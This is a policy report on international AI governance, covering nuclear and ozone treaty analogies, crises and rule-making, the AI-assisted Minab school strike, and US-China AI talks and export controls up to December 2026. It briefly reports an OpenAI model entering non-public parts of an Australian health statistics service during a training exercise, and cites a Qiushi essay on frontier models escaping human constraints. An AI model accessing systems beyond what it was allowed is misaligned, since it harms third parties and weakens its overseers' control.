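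Horowitz and Kahn (2025) make a blunter criticism in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They argue that the nuclear system is essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. In their view, this is true of plutonium and enriched uranium but not of chips, because smugglers move chips, China can learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. They add that even a crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually. They concede that superintelligence, the case that most concerns advocates of a treaty, might be an exception.

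Others reply that AI does resemble nuclear technology in some ways. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that nuclear material, like advanced chips, can be counted and comes from a concentrated supply chain. Vermeer (2024) argues in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that a nuclear-style system may suit AI that could do broad harm, is expensive to build and relies on physical assets that others can monitor. Frontier training in large data centres fits that description better than a small model that anyone can download.

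In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich thinks critics also make the nuclear case look too neat. She points out that governments negotiated the line between peaceful and dangerous uses, rather than finding it in the technology, and that most proliferation crises have been disputes over where it lies. Hiroshima also did not quickly persuade leaders that they could stop the bomb from spreading. So the lack of a clear line or a shared view of AI today does not rule out a later treaty.

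Private ownership of a technology need not prevent a treaty. Companies made both CFCs and the ingredients of chemical weapons, and some of them came to support the rules. But those companies could give up the dangerous product and keep most of their business, while a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic depends on its most capable models. Such a company might still support an AI treaty if it also bound competitors, as the ozone rules bound DuPont's.

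The Montreal Protocol partly solves the problem of fast change by letting its members tighten existing limits by vote. If members of an AI treaty could lower a limit on computing power the same way, they would not have to ratify a new text each time algorithms improved. But states would have to accept in advance that others could tighten the rules on them, which is harder when the rules cover military power instead of refrigerants.

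The copying of AI models is harder to deal with. Hatz notes that releasing a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel, because a country cannot copy plutonium the way it can copy a file. The closest of the four cases is biological weapons, where a small sample can be grown into a large stock and a weapons laboratory can resemble a medical one. In that case, states agreed to a treaty without inspections, and a great power cheated on a huge scale.

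The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) expects China to cheat in the same way, and cites Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control as a precedent. But the Soviet and Russian record varies with the quality of the checks. Baker found several accusations of violations under the early missile agreements, which had no inspections. Under the three later treaties with extensive inspections, there was only one allegation of serious secret cheating, made by the United States 26 years after the relevant treaty took effect. Better relations may explain part of the difference, since the first of the later treaties dates from the Gorbachev years.

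The greatest difficulty with an AI treaty is that the United States and China would have to restrain themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it mostly restrained others, and because more warheads add little once a country is sure it can retaliate. Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar point at which AI advances would stop adding much strategic value. If they are right, the United States and China may never consider further progress unnecessary. The record is more encouraging for an agreement to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists or smaller states, because Washington and Beijing would have to give up much less. But smaller states might see it as another two-tier system and ask for something in return, such as access to computing power.

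### What a few chosen cases can support

All four cases ended in a treaty, so they cannot show how often the same conditions were present when governments failed to agree. Great-power consent is an especially weak finding, because a treaty that binds the great powers requires their consent by definition. It is more useful to ask what produced that consent, but the only failure here to compare is the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the plan's failure as a single observation and suggest that one large shock might have changed the outcome. They cite a historian's suggestion that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945. They also warn that historians know much more about American decisions than Soviet ones.

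Several conditions also changed together. Ozone-depleting chemicals had few producers and likely substitutes, and the treaty limited trade in them, so nobody can tell whether two of these three conditions would have been enough. The chemical weapons treaty had industry support, unlike the biological weapons treaty, but negotiators also finished it just after the Cold War, when Moscow had become far more willing to admit inspectors. That timing may explain the treaty's inspections as much as industry support does.

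## Whether crises produce binding rules

Governments gave nuclear inspectors stronger powers only after the Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret sites. Several writers expect AI rules to develop similarly, with states arguing until a disaster forces them to agree. If so, reactive governance is the most likely route to binding rules, and states should prepare for it now.

### Why some expect nothing before a shock

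Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that meaningful rules are almost impossible to agree on before advanced AI is in use, partly because incentives are weak. The United States can regulate its companies on its own, and what it wants from other countries mostly concerns other matters, such as manufacturing and military bases. China could not lead an effort alone, because countries that rely on American chips and models would be afraid to follow it. Smaller states have little leverage, and the great powers may see their proposals as a ploy to catch up.

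Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. Leicht cites the muted reaction to an American plan, since withdrawn, that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. Leicht thinks governments that understood the stakes would have bargained hard over their tier, but India and the European Union did not. This evidence is indirect, since governments may have lobbied in private.

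Leicht's last argument is that AI changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. The EU's AI Act began as technical market regulation and almost failed when AI became politically important, because more senior politicians took over and reopened earlier compromises. A treaty would take years, and governments might change their minds several times about which risk it should address. But the AI Act did pass, with rules on general-purpose models that the first draft lacked, which suggests that growing political attention can also strengthen a text.

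*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a Chatham House study, describes how a crisis might change this. In normal times, a ministry, an industry or a legislature can block an agreement with few consequences, because the harm is still hypothetical. A "focusing event", a rare and highly visible shock, gives inaction serious consequences and leaves less time for objections. Authority temporarily passes to leaders or technical experts who can bypass the usual objectors. The opportunity ends when attention moves elsewhere and those objectors regain their influence.

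This mechanism is stronger within a country than between countries. An emergency may let a president overrule a ministry, but nobody can overrule China or the United States if either refuses to sign a treaty. A crisis would have to change the refusing government's mind. Tan doubts that it would, because the prize for winning would remain.

### Five crises and what followed

| Crisis | What governments agreed | Time taken | Legal force | What already existed |
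|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | A direct link between Washington and Moscow | 8 months | A short bilateral agreement | Proposals from disarmament talks |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Duties to report nuclear accidents, and a system for requesting help | 5 months | Binding | The IAEA and its voluntary guidelines |
| Financial crisis, September 2008 | Basel III, which requires banks to hold more capital | 27 months | None until countries write it into their own laws | The Basel Committee and two earlier sets of rules |
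| WannaCry cyberattack, May 2017 | No new international rules | – | – | Voluntary UN norms from 2015 |
| COVID-19, January 2020 | Amended health regulations, then a pandemic agreement | Over 4 years, then over 5 | The amendments bind states that did not reject them; the agreement needs ratification | The World Health Organization (WHO) and its 2005 regulations |

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The hotline fixed that problem without requiring either side to give up any weapons. A real limit followed in August 1963, when the two powers and Britain signed a ban on all but underground nuclear tests. Negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty in less than two weeks, but they were building on years of earlier talks and a British and American draft from August 1962.

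After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted that September, requires a state to tell others promptly about a release that could affect them. It entered into force a month later. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the speed partly to the IAEA, which gave governments a place to negotiate, and partly to a danger that nobody could ignore. The convention sets no safety standards for reactors. A treaty on reactor safety came only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports.

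The financial crisis produced much more detailed rules, but without a treaty. Governments turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board in 2009, and the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators, published the Basel III standards in December 2010. The committee has no legal authority over its members, but it reviews how they apply the standards, and in 2014 its reviewers judged the European Union's rules "materially non-compliant". Basel III therefore has outside checks without being binding, like the nuclear deal with Iran. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, although the crisis had hurt them too.

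The WannaCry attack of May 2017 is better evidence of a national response to a crisis than of an international one. WannaCry was malicious software that locked users out of their files and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain responded by centralising its handling of cyberattacks. Wilkinson and colleagues think the attack helped clarify that hospitals are off limits, but they concede that it produced "minimal international governance". The UN norms they cite were already two years old, and a UN expert group working on further norms broke up without agreement a month after the attack.

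COVID-19 was by far the deadliest of the five, with estimates of 19 to 36 million excess deaths. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that it left few or no lasting international mechanisms, which is slightly too harsh. WHO members amended their binding health regulations in 2024 and adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. But the United States rejected the amendments, and countries could not sign the agreement until they had agreed on an annex about sharing pathogen samples and the benefits of studying them. The amount of harm a crisis causes is evidently a poor guide to how fast or firmly governments respond.

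The two quickest agreements, after Cuba and Chernobyl, required states to communicate with each other. The test ban was the only agreement within a year of a crisis that put a binding limit on what great powers could do, and the parties could check compliance largely with their own instruments. On this record, an AI crisis is more likely to produce a duty to report accidents, or an emergency line between Washington and Beijing, than a verified limit on frontier AI.

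### Crises that produced little

Histories of treaties tend to begin with the crisis that came before the treaty, so they leave out crises that no treaty followed. Suppose there were 200 international crises and 20 binding treaties in some period, and 15 of those treaties each followed a different crisis. Then 75% of the treaties would have followed a crisis, but only 7.5% of the crises would have been followed by a treaty. Nobody has a complete enough list of crises involving dangerous technologies to calculate the actual share that were followed by a treaty.

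Nuclear power allows a rough comparison, because it has had three famous accidents and the IAEA already existed at the time of each:

- The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led mainly to a national response. American regulators tightened their rules, and the industry set up its own body to inspect plants.
- Chernobyl led to two binding conventions within five months.
- The Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011 led to a voluntary IAEA action plan. Switzerland proposed a binding amendment on reactor safety, but in 2015 governments settled for a declaration.

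Only Chernobyl spread heavy contamination across many borders, and the Soviet silence showed the need for a duty to notify other countries. That duty existed by the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, so the remaining proposals were about how countries ran their own reactors, where governments are more reluctant to accept international rules. An AI accident that harmed one country might likewise lead to new rules only there.

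The cases Wilkinson and colleagues study include COVID-19, which they count as a failure. From these cases they infer that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers equally, people trust the relevant experts, and institutions for coordination already exist. But they cannot test these conditions on the same cases that suggested them. Chernobyl, which they mention only briefly, does not fit the condition of equal harm well. It hurt the Soviet Union and its neighbours far more than the United States, and one government was plainly to blame.

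Some of the agreements these writers cite did not follow a sudden shock. Leicht cites the 1922 naval treaty, which came when Britain could no longer afford the naval arms race, and the 2015 deal with Iran, which was meant to prevent it from building a nuclear bomb. Wilkinson and colleagues' main example of a text prepared in advance is a draft amendment to the Montreal Protocol on another group of refrigerant gases, which governments adopted in 2016 once enough of them supported it. In all three cases, incentives changed without a disaster. The claim that serious rules need a crisis is therefore too strong. The record fits a weaker claim, that rules have to wait until the main powers consider the status quo worse for them than an agreement, and a crisis is one way for that to happen.

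### The school strike in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The article also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven, the US military's AI-enabled targeting system, had recommended the site as a target.

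Sources still disagree about how far AI was to blame. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) relays press reports, based on accounts from US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, the company behind Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a human made the final decision. All three accounts could be true, since an officer might have approved a target that working software suggested from old data.

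The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes further than the evidence in the article. The article relays Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review, according to which reliance on AI was one contributing cause alongside old satellite images and staff cuts. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported that American lawmakers demanded the findings in July. According to Newsweek, the Pentagon had still not released them by November 26.

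The clearest change since the strike has been national. US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The American military treated the failure partly as a reason to use more AI. Internationally, the UN mission judged the strike under the existing laws of war and did not make rules for AI. A weak response was likely under Wilkinson and colleagues' conditions, because the cause was contested and the harm fell on one side of a war. A shock is unlikely to persuade governments to regulate AI while the main evidence about AI's role is secret.

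### The cryptography disclosure

The cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 were a warning rather than a disaster. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They are withholding their methods, and they say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

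The US government had already responded on December 2. Three agencies said that AI companies had disclosed the discoveries, and the National Security Agency urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption, *Feds* reported (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Eight technology companies backed the call the same day, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

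The response quickly spread to close allies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels and confirmed on December 3 that it was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The centre kept its end-of-2030 deadline for migrating the most important systems, but stressed that the deadline was not optional. Australian agencies also urged organisations to move faster (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Three days after the first announcement, it was too early to tell whether a wider international response would follow.

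Governments could act this fast because the remedy already existed. The American standards body had published new encryption standards in 2024 to guard against future quantum computers, and the companies say the weaknesses do not affect those standards. This supports Wilkinson and colleagues' view that crises speed up the use of existing tools more than they create new ones. But each country can adopt an encryption standard for its own protection without trusting a rival, whereas a limit on AI development would protect a country only if its rivals also complied.

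The disclosure may even strengthen the case for racing. The joint statement notes that American labs are not the only ones doing such research, and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. China also has no access to the classified channels that informed Britain. This secrecy may be sensible, since the details could help attackers, but it makes a shared assessment of the danger harder to reach.

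Other warnings in 2026 led to calls for better defences. In August, OpenAI and more than 100 other companies predicted a surge in AI-powered cyberattacks within months and asked governments and businesses to prepare (Cirrone, *OpenAI, 100+ companies warn of coming surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*, 2026). In October, after a string of hacking incidents involving leading developers' models, Australia's defence minister urged people to update their computers (The Straits Times, *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*, 2026). Such defences are useful whatever other countries do, so governments can adopt them without negotiating.

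### Drafting treaties in advance

Leicht recommends preparing texts before a crisis, as do Wilkinson and colleagues. Leicht wants narrow proposals, written in the language of the field they affect, that leaders could adopt in part at an emergency meeting. Wilkinson and colleagues propose that states settle a draft's scope and main duties early, divide it into modules that negotiators can match to the crisis, and rely on existing bodies to carry it out. States would also agree in advance on "red lines", such as the use of AI to design biological weapons, and on what should happen if someone crosses one.

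The main argument for drafting rules before a crisis is that rules written in a hurry can be bad. Leicht cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning, because leaders set aside expert advice to satisfy voters who wanted to punish Germany. An AI crisis might similarly produce a treaty that targets whichever country or company seemed to be at fault but does little about the underlying danger. Haste also favours those already involved in the negotiations, as poorer countries found after the financial crisis. A draft that many governments had discussed beforehand would reduce both risks.

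A draft prepared in advance can also be wrong. Leicht's point about speed applies here too, because negotiators who prepare for a biological attack may face a financial crash instead, and a threshold based on today's training methods may soon be useless. Modular texts help with the first problem. A clause that makes the rules expire or requires a review after, say, two years would help with the second, and would also limit the damage from a hasty mistake. But rules with an expiry date could lapse without a replacement, as New START did.

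The more serious difficulty is that the drafts would leave the hardest questions open. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that states could postpone questions such as enforcement, cost sharing and limits on sovereignty until the treaty is ready for approval. That may be acceptable for a duty to report accidents, because the Chernobyl convention works without inspectors. But for a limit on frontier AI, those questions include who may enter a data centre and what they may see there. Postponing them would leave negotiators to settle them during a crisis, when each side might be least willing to show a rival its weaknesses.

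Drafting rules before a crisis still takes little work compared with negotiating from nothing, and an unused draft does little harm unless governments treat it as a substitute for acting earlier. That would be a dangerous mistake if the first serious crisis were a loss of control over a highly capable system. Waiting for a crisis works only if governments survive it with enough time and authority to write rules, as they did after Chernobyl and the financial crisis.

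## Talks between the United States and China, 2024 to 2026

The quickest agreements after past crises, such as the duty to report nuclear accidents after Chernobyl, were about communication. The United States and China have also started with communication, but without a comparable crisis. Since 2024 they have agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to one American official, to keep humans involved in military decisions. They have not agreed to any limits on what their companies build.

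### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and each government published its own account. No second round followed while Joe Biden was president.

Biden and President Xi Jinping got further on one narrow point in Lima on November 16, 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, in nearly the same words, so neither could easily deny it later. They gave up little by making the commitment, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine make that decision, and they proposed no way to verify compliance.

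In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua University's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Liu compared the two governments' accounts in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* and found that each government meant something different by the "strategic stability" they both announced.

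The new dialogue began in New York on September 20, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

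Trump and Xi met at the White House on September 24, and their governments published separate statements over the next two days. Both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another session due by November. China's foreign ministry added that the countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The memorandum would cover military crises in general, not only those involving AI.

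The two governments use different names for the subject of their dialogue. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese foreign ministry called the same forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". If "super intelligence" covers only the most advanced systems, an incident involving an older or smaller model might fall outside the incident channel.

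### What the incident channel leaves undefined

A direct line between two leaders, like the Cold War hotline, can work without a definition of an emergency because a leader who is worried enough will use it. An alert system for incidents inside companies must define an incident, so that companies know what to tell their government and officials can decide what to pass on. The United States and China have not said publicly what counts as an incident, who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

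A recent case shows why the definition matters. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual records. The two governments have published nothing that settles whether the United States should have told China about this. The harm was slight and fell on a third country, but a rival might well want to know about such an incident because its own models might also get into outside systems during training.

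If the model had instead entered a Chinese ministry's network, an alert would have been very useful but also very awkward, because Washington would have been telling Beijing that an American company's software had broken into Chinese government computers. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical event for an attack. The people using the channel would have had to explain what the model had done and persuade the other side that nobody had ordered it. Trade negotiators set up the channel, but they are unlikely to be the right people to run it.

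An alert can also give away secrets, because a government that explains how a model escaped its controls reveals something about the model's capabilities to its rival. This is the transparency-security trade-off again. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also cited by EconoTimes, suggests that the two countries start by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information. That might be enough to build working relationships, but the most serious incidents would probably involve the most sensitive systems.

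Neither government could tell whether the other's silence meant that nothing had happened, because a model that misbehaves inside its developer's own network leaves no trace abroad. When a government hides a nuclear accident, the fallout eventually exposes it.

The November session might have settled some of these points, but it is unclear whether it took place. On November 10 Bessent said that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, and that the two sides expected to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the governments had not announced a date for the session. Neither China's official account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's remarks after it mention the session. The leaders' conversation may have replaced it.

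### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a rule for military AI. He gave two versions of the rule, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). One was that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

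The first rule would require a person to take part each time a system chose a target. The second would let a general approve an operation on Monday and leave software to choose the targets for the rest of the week. Even the first might not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, where David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. A rule that a human must be involved does not require that person to have good information or enough time to use it.

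Beijing's published account does not confirm either version. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and to keep AI always under human control, according to *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, the report of the meeting by China's state news agency Xinhua (杨 and 王, 2026). The report does not mention military decisions. Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's, but Xi had said much the same in Washington in September. Neither Bessent nor Xinhua referred to a written text.

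Trump gave a different account of the result. He told NBC that both leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The Shenzhen understanding therefore covers many more decisions than the Lima statement, but there is much less evidence that both sides accepted it. If a Chinese commander let an AI system launch a conventional strike, the United States could not cite a Chinese statement from the meeting that ruled out such a strike. The table shows what each step added.

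| Step | Who took part | What they undertook | How they recorded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Government officials | Nothing beyond the talks | Separate accounts |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | To keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control | Matching accounts |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | To start a dialogue on AI | No joint text on AI |
| New York, September 2026 | The leaders of the trade teams | Nothing, though the US proposed incident alerts | Official remarks |
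| Washington, September 2026 | Trump and Xi | To continue the dialogue, open an incident channel and sign a military crisis memorandum | Separate statements that largely agree |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | To involve humans in military decisions, according to Bessent | One side's description |

None of these steps is known to have created a legal duty, a way of checking compliance or a consequence for a breach. Participation is the only sign of the binding path, but it is a strong one, because the two countries that lead frontier AI are both taking part and their leaders are personally involved. The meetings are also evidence against a complete turn to isolationism, at least between these two governments. There is little sign of norm erosion so far, but if Beijing or Washington stopped repeating the Lima commitment, that would be one. The incident channel is partly reactive,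 since it would operate only after something had gone wrong, but the governments agreed to it in advance.

### What each side says about the danger

In public, Trump talks about AI mostly as a race to win. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the White House talks, he posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too. Hours later, Xi stood beside Trump and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Roytburg. In Shenzhen, BigGo Finance reports, Trump again opposed "strong regulations".

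Trump sounds more worried in China's account of the White House talks. *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (李 and 颜, 2026), another Xinhua report, says he told Xi that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it. This is the Chinese side's paraphrase, so it deserves less weight than Trump's own posts. Still, a president can oppose AI regulation at home and also want a rival country to report its AI accidents.

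The clearest Chinese statement of the danger appeared in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. The essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026).

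The essay is better evidence of Chinese thinking than a remark made beside an American president, because many of the journal's readers are Party officials, but it does not commit the government to anything. Two months earlier, China's foreign ministry had dismissed a call for slower development by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The essay and the ministry's statement do not necessarily conflict, because Amodei had also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China, and Beijing may have objected to that request rather than to his call for slower development.

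Both governments also have reasons to talk this way whatever they believe. The country that is behind gains if the leading country slows down, so it has a motive to stress the danger, while the leading country has a motive to play it down. If their statements are sincere, China's payoffs might be those of a trust game, and American payoffs closer to those of a prisoner's dilemma. In that case, reassuring each side about the other's intentions would not be enough, because the American government would also have to change its mind about the danger or about how much it gains by leading.

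### Why the talks revived

Good personal relations between Trump and Xi explain some of the timing. They met three times in 2026 and expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug. If personal relations were the main cause, the talks would be fragile, since they would depend on both men staying in office and on good terms. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the new working-level contacts look like an attempt to make the stability more durable.

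Trade bargaining has affected the talks more visibly. The same two officials lead on both subjects, and they held the first AI session during a round of trade talks. Looser American chip controls were also among Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg. But Xi still asked for more communication on AI after Washington tightened the controls again three days before Shenzhen, which is some evidence that he wasn't offering AI talks mainly to get chips. He may simply have been patient, as the two countries' trade truce was due to expire in January.

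Fear of AI had clearly grown by September. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributes AI's place at the top of the leaders' agenda to concern about catastrophic risks. But Trump and Xi had agreed to start the dialogue in May, before OpenAI's model entered the Australian system and before Amodei's essay, so those events cannot explain the decision to talk. They may explain why the talks turned to incident alerts. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead. That explanation fits poorly with the fact that Washington proposed nothing that would slow China down.

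The small burden on each country explains the content of the agreements better than any of these causes. Neither country has to slow its research, admit an inspector or publish anything about its models, so Trump could accept the channel in the same week that he rejected new controls. The small burden can't explain the timing, because a channel would have been just as light a burden in 2025. Most plausibly, the summits and trade talks provided the occasion, worry about AI was part of the reason for the choice of subject, and both leaders then picked commitments that required very little of them.

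### A first step or a substitute

Those who see the talks as a first step expect little from any single meeting. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press before the Washington summit that a formal agreement "may be near impossible". She thought it would be enough for the two leaders to create political space by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reports that analysts considered the AI channel more important in the long run than the extension of the tariff truce. Officials who exchange alerts and testing methods would learn whom to call and which facts the other side is willing to share, which negotiators of a later agreement would need to know.

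Amodei suggested a different order to the UN Security Council in September. Governments would start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then create a global alert system. The United States and China have started with a bilateral alert system and skipped the first two steps. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since the Cold War hotline also came before the test ban, but without agreed rules, countries can use an alert system to report accidents but not violations.

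The talks could also take the place of a firmer agreement. A government under pressure to act can point to a dialogue and a channel while development continues unchanged, and each summit can announce the same dialogue again. Trump's statement about leaving AI exactly where it is fits this interpretation. The general "action plan" for strategic stability that the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen to draw up would fit it too, if AI turns out to be one item among many. The talks would still have some value, because a warning might prevent a misunderstanding even if it never led to a treaty. They would do harm if other countries, or the two governments themselves, took them as a reason not to negotiate limits.

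Both readings fit the evidence up to early December 2026, but they lead to different expectations. If the channel is a first step, the governments should soon agree on a threshold for alerts, name the offices responsible and hold sessions between summits. Beijing should also state the Shenzhen rule on military decisions in its own words, as it did for nuclear weapons in 2024. A session held during a quarrel over tariffs or Taiwan would be good evidence that the dialogue no longer depended on the leaders' friendship. If the channel is a substitute, the leaders will probably praise the dialogue in Miami and afterwards without taking any of these steps, and officials will cite it when they turn down other proposals.

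The content of later talks would be stronger evidence than their number. A joint exercise in which each side sent the other a mock alert would test the channel with almost no political risk, so a refusal to hold one would be a bad sign. An agreement to let the other side confirm even one fact about a model or a data centre would be stronger evidence than an exercise, because it would be the first step that carried a security risk. A real alert about an accident that embarrassed the sender would also be stronger evidence, but the two governments might keep it secret from outsiders.

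## Export controls and national licensing as evidence of isolationism

While the United States and China were setting up their AI dialogue in 2026, both tightened national control over chips, models and know-how. Washington restricted the overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent, and for 18 days it barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. Beijing drafted export controls of its own. States had few shared rules on AI to turn away from, and none that limited chips or models, so much of the new control, though it looks like isolationism, has filled a gap.

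### How the chip controls work

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Exporters need a licence, which the Commerce Department can refuse, even for chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered as well as where the chips are going. In May 2026 the department confirmed that exports to a Chinese company's subsidiary need a licence wherever the subsidiary operates, a requirement that dates from November 2023, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026).

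Developers could get around this by renting computing power. A Malaysian company, for example, could buy the chips, install them in Malaysia and sell computing time over the internet to a developer in Beijing. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to close this route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo.

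The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed (in trillions of operations per second) multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of such chips or more. Linked data centres count as one, so operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several sites. Operators that were already over the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

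The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where American officials fear that buyers will pass them on. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also leads the AI talks with China, so his department is negotiating with Beijing about AI risk while helping to cut off China's supply of computing power.

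The United States has also loosened some controls. In December 2025 President Trump let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) caps licensed shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped to users in the United States. The November rule also repealed most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its licence category for model weights. The Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced, would have sorted countries into tiers.

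### China's draft list and the quarrel over distillation

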